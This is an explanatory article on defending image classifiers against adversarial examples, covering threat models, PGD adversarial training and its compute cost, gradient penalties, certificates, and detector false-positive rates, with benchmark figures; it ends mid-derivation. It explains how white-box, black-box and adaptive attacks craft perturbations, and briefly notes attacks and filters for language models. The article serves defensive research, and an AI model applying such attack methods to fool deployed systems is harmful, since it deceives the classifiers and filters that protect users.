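# Defending models without adversarial examples in training, and the false positives of detectors

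## Adversarial examples and two ways to sort the defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard illustration, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda. An image classifier labels the original correctly but gets it wrong after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small for the eye to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and also reported that images altered to mislead one network often misled others, including networks trained on different pictures.

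Spam filters, malware scanners and filters for explicit images all face people who gain from a mistake, so the weakness is a security problem. (The doctored road sign that misleads a self-driving car is more famous, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, doubt that many real attackers have a financial reason to try it.) The best-tested defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains it on them. This takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. Researchers have therefore tried attack-free training, which aims to make a model robust without generating any attacks, and detectors, which reject suspicious inputs instead of trying to answer them correctly. Detectors also raise false alarms, rejecting some inputs that nobody has tampered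 with.

### How small is small?

Testing a defence requires a numerical definition of "slightly". In the usual definition, given by Carlini and colleagues, x is a natural input, D measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label that the attacker chose beforehand.

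The definition leans on an assumption, namely that a change within the budget never alters the true answer. A panda with every pixel moved by a hair is still a panda. What really matters is whether a person would still see a panda, but nobody can write human perception down as a formula, so a distance stands in for it. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, describe the three in common use:

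- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget may alter every value in the image, each by at most ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up, take the root.
- The ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed and ignores by how much.

Most of the results below use ℓ∞ or ℓ2. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a typical ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this budget in *Position* as their example of a simple, well-defined limit.

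A robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm and its ε, because budgets in different norms do not convert into one another. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every number to change by 8/255, which produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a uniform change of only a little over 2/255. Yet it also allows a single value to change by half the brightness range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits.

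Real attackers don't respect either limit. Carlini and colleagues concede this, and also that a model that survives small bounded changes may still be unsafe in practice. They defend testing with such changes because a model that fails the test will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker.

### Why tiny changes add up

A simple classifier for those 3,072 values multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. To push a cat picture towards "dog" with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by the full 8/255.

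One such move shifts the score by 8/255 × 0.01, or about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 3,072 moves push in the same direction, and together they shift the score by

8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

A picture that scored 0.9 for "cat" now comes out as "dog". (This ignores values already at the end of the scale, which cannot move further.) *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that in general the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the ℓ∞ size of the change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Doubling the number of values therefore doubles the shift without changing ε.

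If each value instead goes up or down with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical shift is then about 0.017, roughly 1/55 of what the attacker achieved by changing each value by the same amount. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

The effect is easy to find in real linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% after an ℓ∞ change of 0.25. That is a large change, but the images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the digits.

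The same arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain why deep networks, which are not linear, fail. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because such networks behave almost linearly around any given input. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) relay an objection by Tanay and Griffin: if the attacker's shift grows with the number of values, so does the score of the unaltered image, and the attacker may gain no advantage. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise of near-linearity and found networks to be markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the theory requires. The linear example is still the clearest demonstration of how small changes accumulate.

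### What the attacker knows, and what a test can prove

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know and what they may change, which is set by the budget. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute exactly which way to push each input value. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, but may be able to send it queries and read the answers. They can also build a substitute model, attack that, and count on the altered inputs to fool the original too.

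An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it targets. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive, because a researcher who has every weight of a defended model can still run a stock attack written for other models, and that attack can fail even if the defence is weak. Carlini and colleagues regard tests with non-adaptive attacks as nearly worthless and assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. For detectors, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows its type and training method, and one who has the detector itself.

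Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when each input may be altered in the worst way within the budget. Robust accuracy is very hard to measure because one successful alteration is enough for an image to count as an error. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of permitted alterations has nearly 3,800 digits. Random sampling can't be relied on to find the successful ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

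Researchers use attacks to set an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy and certificates to set a lower bound. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and the best available attack breaks 400 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%. This bound is empirical, and a better attack can only lower it. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given radius alters the model's answer on an input. If 300 of the images have a correct answer and a certificate covering the whole attack budget, robust accuracy is at least 30%, and no future attack within that budget can push it below 30% unless the proof contains a mistake.

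Certificates are preferable, but their guarantees tend to be modest. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, for ℓ2 changes below 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size is about a third of one brightness step per colour value. Carlini and colleagues also note that the proofs cover only the images tested, so a certified percentage is an estimate of accuracy on new images.

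Evaluating defences that reject inputs requires two more numbers. The true positive rate (TPR), which many papers call the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Papers differ slightly in how they define the TPR. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) counts only attacks that change the classifier's answer. Xu and colleagues report failed attempts separately, since detecting one may give early warning that somebody is probing the system.

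Neither rate is informative alone, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100% but also an FPR of 100%. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and reject inputs that score above a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers both rates. Carlini and colleagues ask for the whole curve of TPR against FPR instead of one favourable point. When a detector sits in front of a classifier, an attacker's altered input has to get the wrong label and also pass as harmless.

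### Two questions about any defence

Defences can be sorted by whether training generates adversarial examples, and by whether the defence tries to answer attacked inputs correctly or rejects them. These two properties are independent, so there are four kinds of defence.

| | Answers attacked inputs correctly | Rejects attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training generates adversarial examples | Adversarial training | A detector network trained on attacked images |
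| Training generates none | Randomized smoothing | Feature squeezing |

Goodfellow and colleagues' early form of adversarial training gave equal weight to clean images and attacked ones generated during training. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the test used the same attack as the training, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. This is roughly what one would expect, because random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out.

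Randomized smoothing also uses noise, but adds it at prediction time. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), the method adds random noise to the input, runs the classifier on the noisy versions and averages the predictions. Cohen and colleagues proved how far an attacker can move the input before the averaged prediction can change. The underlying classifier only has to do well on noisy images, so training it doesn't require generating attacks.

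Whether a defence has a certificate or only empirical results does not depend on whether it uses adversarial training. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) added adversarial training to smoothing and raised certified ImageNet accuracy from 49% to 56% at the same ℓ2 radius. The averaging in smoothing provides the certificate, however the underlying classifier was trained.

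Some detectors also need generated attacks for training. Metzen and colleagues produced an attacked copy of every training image, froze the classifier, and trained a small side network to tell originals from copies. Such a detector depends on which attacks its makers choose, much as adversarial training does. In their experiments, it also worked on attacks that were similar to the one used in training or weaker, so stronger or dissimilar attacks may still evade it.

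Feature squeezing needs no attacked images to set its threshold. Xu and colleagues simplify the image, for instance by blurring it or reducing the number of colours, and compare the classifier's output before and after. If the two outputs differ too much, the system rejects the input. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of legitimate training images exceed it, which means they choose the FPR using harmless data alone. However, the combinations of simplifications they report as best are the ones that caught most of a set of known attacks, so adversarial examples can influence a defence through its designer's choices even when no part of it is fitted to them.

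Whether rejecting an input is useful depends on what the system does next. Xu and colleagues imagine an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects an attack, and Metzen and colleagues imagine a semi-autonomous system that calls in a human. Without such a fallback, a rejection is another kind of failure, and the only kind that harmless users will encounter.

With language models, the altered input is text, and there is no agreed distance for limiting how much an attacker may change. Rando and colleagues argue that a harmful output is harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Without a limit on the attacker, robust accuracy and certificates lose their exact meaning. The two sorting questions still apply, as do TPR and FPR, because a prompt filter also catches some share of attacks and blocks some share of harmless requests.

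## What adversarial training gains from generated attacks, and what it costs

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average error on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average error on the worst permitted version of each image. Madry and colleagues gave this idea its standard form in 2017, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses it:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

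Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and δ the attacker's change. The loss L grows as the model f_θ becomes less confident in the correct label. The max is the highest loss that any change within the budget ε can cause, and the min means choosing the weights that make this loss lowest on average. Researchers call this the min-max objective.

### One training step

Finding the exact maximum is out of reach for a deep network of useful size, so training approximates it with an attack. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that each increase the loss. (Increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.) Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use typical settings for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour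 photographs in ten classes. The budget is 8/255, and the attack takes ten steps of 2/255. For each batch of images, training then goes like this:

1. Add a random change within the budget to each image.
2. Run the altered images through the model, compute the loss, and work backwards through the network to find out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss.
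4. Cut any total change larger than 8/255 back to 8/255. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from 2 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Update the weights once, using the altered images with their original labels.

Suppose a pixel value starts with a random change of +3, counted in 255ths, and the loss keeps rising with brightness. The change goes to +5, then +7, and then +8, because the projection cuts +9 back to the budget. The direction can also reverse, since the attack recomputes it after every step, when all the other values have changed too. A one-step attack computes the direction only once, so it works well only if the network behaves almost linearly across the whole budget.

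After the update, training discards the altered images and attacks the next batch from scratch, using the new weights. The benefit is that the model keeps training on attacks that target its current weaknesses. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier described earlier, the attacker's best move depends on the sign of each weight. Once training flips some of those signs, images made against the old weights push some values in a harmless direction, and a new attack is needed to find what still works. A fixed collection of attacked images would become outdated in the same way.

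### How robust the resulting models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a better attack. As of 2 April 2026, its CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 includes these models:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
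| "Free" training, 2019 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Single-step training, 2020 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Best model on the leaderboard, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks differ in size, so small gaps between rows mean little. The gap between the first row and the rest is meaningful, because without a defence the attacks succeed on every image.

The best model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has held first place since 2024. Its score, like every empirical result, is only an upper bound on its true robustness. A modified version called MeanSparse scored higher, at 75.28% under AutoAttack, until an attack that worked around the modification lowered its score to 73.10%.

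The leaderboard excludes models that make random choices when answering, because such models often just make attacks harder to compute (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench* documentation). In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy for a randomised network trained without attacks. They used a different test protocol and warn against comparing that figure directly with the leaderboard. The network's clean accuracy is also lower than that of the large adversarially trained models.

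Accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model on RobustBench as of 3 April 2026 reaches 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) claimed a record 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet against ℓ∞ attacks, using a model with a billion weights and a billion training images. ImageNet tests usually allow perturbations of only 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, so this result isn't directly comparable to the CIFAR-10 record, though the two figures are close.

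### The compute bill

An attack of K steps needs K forward and backward passes through the network, and the weight update needs one more. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, therefore estimates that adversarial training takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 11 times as much for a ten-step attack.

The real multiple is somewhat lower because an attack step takes less compute than a weight update. In ordinary training, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so a full step is equivalent to three. The attack needs gradients only for the image, not the weights, which halves the compute for the backward pass. Each attack step is therefore equivalent to two forward passes, and ten steps to 20. Bartoldson and colleagues add one pass over the clean images and six more for a loss that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images.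 The total is 27 forward passes against 3, or 9 times the compute of ordinary training.

Training time can grow by less than the number of attack steps suggests. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) reports timings for a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One pass through the training data took roughly 5.4 seconds with ordinary training, 32.3 with ten attack steps and 110.5 with forty, or about 6 and 20 times as long. The attack steps have to run one after another, since each starts from the change the last one produced, so extra hardware can't run them all at once.

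On top of this multiple, robust models need far more data. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures to be sorted into ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on some 300 million different synthetic images, made by image generators, and showed it 500 million in total, counting repeats. The run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They note that requirements like these have led researchers to question whether anyone can make much larger models robust, including language models, where the training attacks would be prompts or changes to internal states.

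Some of the spending was waste. To find out how much, they trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic data, one of these formulas reduces to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the fit sets the other values. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither touches E. The fit showed that the previous record holder was too large for its compute budget. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same compute on more images, beat it by about one percentage point.

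The fit also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% regardless of compute. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the record run. Such a long extrapolation is doubtful, and it assumes that training methods don't change. But even if it is off by a factor of a thousand, scaling up current methods is not a practical way to close the gap.

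The figure is 90% and not 100% because people also struggle with many of the attacked images that fool the model. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under attack and judged 727 to be invalid, meaning that the altered picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the model and most of the human viewers agreed on the same wrong class. So the assumption that a change within the budget never alters the true answer fails for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255, at least when the attacker targets a robust model. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

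The human study had only three viewers, all from the research team, and the 90% figure assumes that they would have correctly labelled every image the model got right. The evidence that invalid images exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for their exact number. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid images, in which case adversarial training sometimes teaches the model a wrong label.

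### What harmless users pay

The 2018 version of PGD training cut clean accuracy from 94.78% to 87.14%, even though it used a larger network than ordinary training did. That means 1,286 errors instead of 522 on the 10,000 unmodified test images. An adversarially trained model doesn't reject inputs, so it has no false positives in the strict sense, but the 764 extra errors affect legitimate users, just as a detector's false positives do.

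Training on more data has recovered much of the lost clean accuracy. A network of the same design as the ordinary one on the leaderboard, trained adversarially with 20 million synthetic images, reaches 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. More compute can therefore make up part of the loss, but not all of it. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy of models without a robustness requirement at close to 100%, well above their own model's 93.68%.

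The usual explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that adversarial training has to keep the model's answer constant in a region around every training image, which forces it to draw more complicated boundaries between classes. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested which images are responsible. The experiment weakened or removed the training attacks only on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that an attack could flip with a tenth of the usual budget. Robust accuracy barely changed, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images instead badly hurt robustness. This suggests that full-strength attacks on borderline images reduce clean accuracy and add almost no robustness, so some of the trade-off comes from the training recipe and could be avoided. The experiment used one fairly small network, and it doesn't show how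 much of the loss would remain with a better recipe.

### Changes that training did not cover

Protection also weakens against attacks outside the training budget. Johnson and Rim trained a digit classifier with a 40-step attack whose ℓ2 budget was 7.5% of the image's ℓ2 norm. Its accuracy was 96.64% at that budget, 76.03% at twice that budget, and 47.76% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. An undefended model scored 0% under the same ℓ∞ attack, so some of the protection carried over to another norm.

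Much of the drop may come from the size of the attack rather than the change of norm, because the ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 allows an ℓ2 distance about three times as large as the largest ℓ2 budget in the test. This is little help to a defender, since a real attacker can choose both the norm and the size.

A model that resists worst-case changes of up to 8/255 per value can still do much worse than an undefended model on foggy images. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three models trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog was a bad case, and they report that adversarial training does help on average across the many kinds of corruption in the same benchmark.

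### Cheaper attacks

One way to speed up adversarial training is to use less computation to generate the attacks. *Adversarial Training for Free!* reports that 7-step PGD training of one CIFAR-10 network took about four days on a single graphics card. Its "free" training reduces this time by using one backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the image.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) describes a procedure in which each backward pass updates the weights and moves the perturbation by one step. A single step makes a weak attack, so training repeats each batch m times in a row and carries the perturbation over between repeats. It also divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. However, each perturbation is slightly out of date, because the weights have changed since the attack computed it.

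The saving depends on that division. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) counted 80 million backward passes for "free" training with eight repeats, the same number as for 7-step PGD training, presumably because that comparison did not shorten the schedule. Four repeats took 40 million. The paper also found that repeating a batch too many times makes training unstable, because the network starts to lose what it learned from earlier batches.

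Single-step training took only 20 million. It starts from a random change to the input, takes one large attack step and then updates the weights, so each batch needs two backward passes. *Fast is better than free* (2020) argued for this method. The paper's leaderboard model uses a smaller network than the 2018 PGD model. Its robust accuracy is within a percentage point of the PGD model's, but its clean accuracy is about four points lower.

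Single-step training can also fail abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy rises for a while. Then, sometimes within a single pass through the data, accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses to nearly zero, while accuracy against the single-step training attack stays high. This happens because the network has become so curved around the training images that one large step lands somewhere harmless, although damaging changes still exist within the budget. Running a multi-step attack on a few held-out images during training exposes the collapse. Johnson and Rim point to a way of preventing it, which is to penalise gradients that differ in direction between neighbouring inputs.

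### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim's own method, published in August 2026, trains without generated attacks. It applies to networks whose layers multiply their input by weights and then set negative values to zero. For each layer, the method records what this zeroing changed and carries the difference through the remaining layers without further zeroing to get a shift in the class scores. Training adds a random multiple of the shift, between −1 and 1, to the model's actual scores and penalises the model if the shifted scores favour a different answer.

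The method therefore perturbs only the output, so no altered images are used in training. The shifts don't depend on the correct label, so they aren't chosen to produce the worst case. This is attack-free training as defined here, although the paper's title includes the words "adversarial training". It also differs from gradient penalties, which skip the attack but still compute how the output or loss responds to each input value.

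One pass through the data took 12.7 seconds, about as long as PGD training with three steps and less than an eighth as long as with forty. The table gives accuracy on MNIST under ℓ2 attacks, with the budget as a share of the image's own length:

| Budget | Ordinary training | Johnson and Rim's method | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
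| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim stress that their method matches PGD training up to a budget of 0.02, but at that budget the undefended model still gets 98.63% right, so there is hardly any robustness to gain. The comparison is more informative at larger budgets, where the method clearly beats ordinary training but falls clearly short of 3-step PGD, which takes about as much compute. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 the gap widens, and the new method gets 12.57% right while 3-step PGD gets 38.42%. Johnson and Rim also chose their model from 25 training runs by validation accuracy, and they don't claim that the results carry over to anything harder than handwritten digits.

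## Limiting a model's sensitivity without attacking it

Johnson and Rim's penalty belongs to an older group of methods that limit how much any small change to the input can alter a model's output, without searching for the most damaging change. Gradient penalties do this during training and take less compute than adversarial training, but they don't prove that the model is robust. Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant and randomized smoothing provide certificates of robustness, but they reduce accuracy on clean inputs or require more compute for every answer.

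### Replacing the attack with a penalty

The gradient of the loss with respect to an image contains one number per pixel value. The number gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as value i rises. For a small change δ,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a plane around x. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker pushes every value by the full ε in the harmful direction, as in the cat-and-dog example, so value i adds ε × |gᵢ|. The sum of the absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which gives

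worst loss within ε ≈ loss(x) + ε × ‖g‖₁

With a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the attacker adds 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the corresponding result for other budgets. For an ℓ2 budget, for example, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient replaces the ℓ1 norm.

A gradient penalty uses the right-hand side as the training loss. The gradient comes from a backward pass on the clean image, so training needs no altered images. Drucker and LeCun proposed the ℓ2 version in 1991, well before research on adversarial examples began, because they expected less sensitive networks to do better on new data.

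Single-step adversarial training minimises nearly the same quantity. Its attack moves every value by ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ, which maximises the approximation. The loss on the attacked image is therefore loss(x) + ε × ‖g‖₁, to first order. If training gives equal weight to clean and attacked images, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, the average loss is loss(x) + (ε/2) × ‖g‖₁, which has the same penalty at half the strength.

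The ℓ1 norm has one term per pixel value, so larger images tend to make a network more sensitive. In the cat-and-dog classifier, the weights had a fixed size, so doubling the number of values doubled the attacker's shift. Real networks start training with smaller weights when each neuron has more inputs, in proportion to 1/√n for n inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for untrained networks of most common designs, sensitivity therefore grows as n × 1/√n = √n rather than n. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so an untrained network should be about 7 times as sensitive to the same ℓ∞ budget. In their experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary training and PGD training, but it faded as the penalty became stronger.

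Gradients were also much smaller on training images than on test images. This is a problem for any penalty that acts only on training images, since an attacker will target new ones.

### When the loss curves

The approximation fails where the slope changes quickly. For example, if the loss is 100t² for a single input value t, the slope at t = 0 is zero, so a gradient penalty has nothing to reduce and a single-step attack has no direction to follow. Yet moving t by 0.1 either way adds 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the loss. A multi-step attack with a random start would find this increase. If it starts at t = 0.02, where the slope is 4, every further step moves t away from zero.

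Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out what a model needs besides a small slope. No attack of size ε can succeed if

gap − bend(ε) ≥ ε × slope

The gap is how far the loss can rise before the answer may become wrong. The slope is the size of the gradient, in the norm that matches the budget ε. The bend is the largest error in the first-order approximation for changes up to ε. For the loss 100t², the bend is 100ε². If the gap is 0.8 and the slope is zero, a budget of 0.05 passes the test because the bend is 0.25, but a budget of 0.1 fails because the bend is 1, which exceeds the gap.

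Researchers can compute the curvature exactly only for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling, so their bound is a rough measure of robustness and not a certificate.

Their penalty partly solves the problem by measuring the slope between two points. It moves the image a distance h in the direction of the gradient and divides the rise in loss by h. For a loss of 100t², the true slope at t = 0.01 is 2. With h = 0.1, the loss rises from 0.01 to 1.21, which gives an estimate of 12. The penalty therefore depends on the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, although at exactly t = 0 the gradient is zero and gives no direction to step in. The method is close to a single-step attack, since it evaluates the loss on an image moved in a harmful direction, but it uses that image only to measure the slope.

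Training ImageNet models with this method took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, about 50% longer than ordinary training. Their reported robustness was competitive with that of adversarial training at the time.

Other researchers penalised the curvature of the loss directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around each image. They trained networks to have a low-curvature loss and reported robustness on a par with adversarial training. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the loss for not being linear near each training image. They reached 47% robust accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which beat the record at the time. Their method still involves some search, but Johnson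 and Rim describe the penalty as allowing training to use fewer PGD steps.

### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Until recently, plain gradient penalties had a poor record on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) made a new case for them in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They started with a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, that had already been trained normally on ImageNet, and trained it for 100 more epochs. The training loss was 0.8 times the usual loss plus 1.2 times the ℓ1 penalty, with ε = 4/255. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same network from the same starting point with three PGD steps. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ budgets, and training time per batch.

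| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| 3-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training at 4/255 in 63% of the time. Both robust models classify about 7 percentage points fewer clean images correctly than the ordinary model, so harmless users see a similar loss of accuracy with either method. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

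At small budgets the two methods performed almost equally well. The comparison slightly favors the penalty, because the PGD model was trained on attacks of 4/255 and might have done better at 1/255 if trained on weaker ones. The gap widened at larger budgets but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255, where both models scored close to zero.

The choice of network explains much of the difference from earlier results. Many older networks use the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so its slope is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces. Training relies on calculating how changes to the weights would affect the penalty, and the jumps make that calculation unreliable. The Swin Transformer uses a smooth activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this explanation on ResNet-50, an older design, by replacing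 ReLU with two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU, and changing nothing else.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean / robust | 3-step PGD: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by 1 or 2 points with PGD training and by more than 23 points with the penalty. With ReLU, the penalised network lost clean accuracy too. Even smooth networks collapsed without an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a low initial learning rate, which may be another reason earlier attempts failed.

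The remaining gap to PGD training seems to come from curvature. The penalised and PGD-trained models have nearly the same slope and curvature at the clean images, but a short way along the attack direction, both quantities rise much faster in the penalised model. This is a mild form of the 100t² problem, because the penalty flattened the loss at the images but affected it less nearby.

Single-step adversarial training matches the penalty to first order, but in the same study it suffered catastrophic overfitting, while the penalised model never did. At one point the adversarially trained model got 52% right against its own single-step attack and 9.78% against a 100-step attack.

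Weak attacks do not appear to explain the robustness. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the length of its other attacks fooled the penalised model on only another 0.02% of images. Images made to fool the adversarially trained model also fooled the penalised model less often than images made to attack it directly, as expected when gradients are informative. However, the developers ran these checks themselves and relied on the variety of attacks in AutoAttack instead of designing a new one against this defence.

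On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small network trained with the penalty reached 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy, while the same network trained with 3-step PGD reached 69.81% and 42.05%. Per 10,000 images, the penalty led to 793 fewer errors on harmless inputs and 245 more successful attacks, which looks like a good trade for many uses. However, the single-step model on the RobustBench leaderboard has higher clean and robust accuracy than both networks, so the PGD baseline was probably weak and the ImageNet comparison is better evidence.

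A last experiment suggests that the gradient's direction matters as well as its size. Gradients concentrate on object edges in robust models but fall mostly on flat areas in ordinary ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with image edges, without limiting the gradients' size. It reached 35.02% robust accuracy and 76.80% clean accuracy on ImageNet, although penalizing gradient size gave much higher robust accuracy.

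### Bounding the slope everywhere

A gradient penalty acts on the slope at the training images, but a certificate needs a limit that holds for every input the attacker can reach. The Lipschitz constant L is such a limit. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. For the loss 100t², with t between −1 and 1, the slope never exceeds 200, so L = 200. If the answer can become wrong only after the loss has risen by 0.8, moving t less than 0.8/200 = 0.004 from 0 cannot cause an error. This guarantee is correct but very cautious, because the slope reaches 200 only at the ends of the range. The loss actually reaches 0.8 at t ≈ 0.089, about 22 times as far from 0.

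In a classifier, L limits how far the list of class scores can move. Let the margin m be the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score, and measure changes to both the image and the scores in ℓ2 distance. To change the answer, an attacker has to close the margin. The way to do so that moves the scores least is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise the rival's by m/2, a distance of

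√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2

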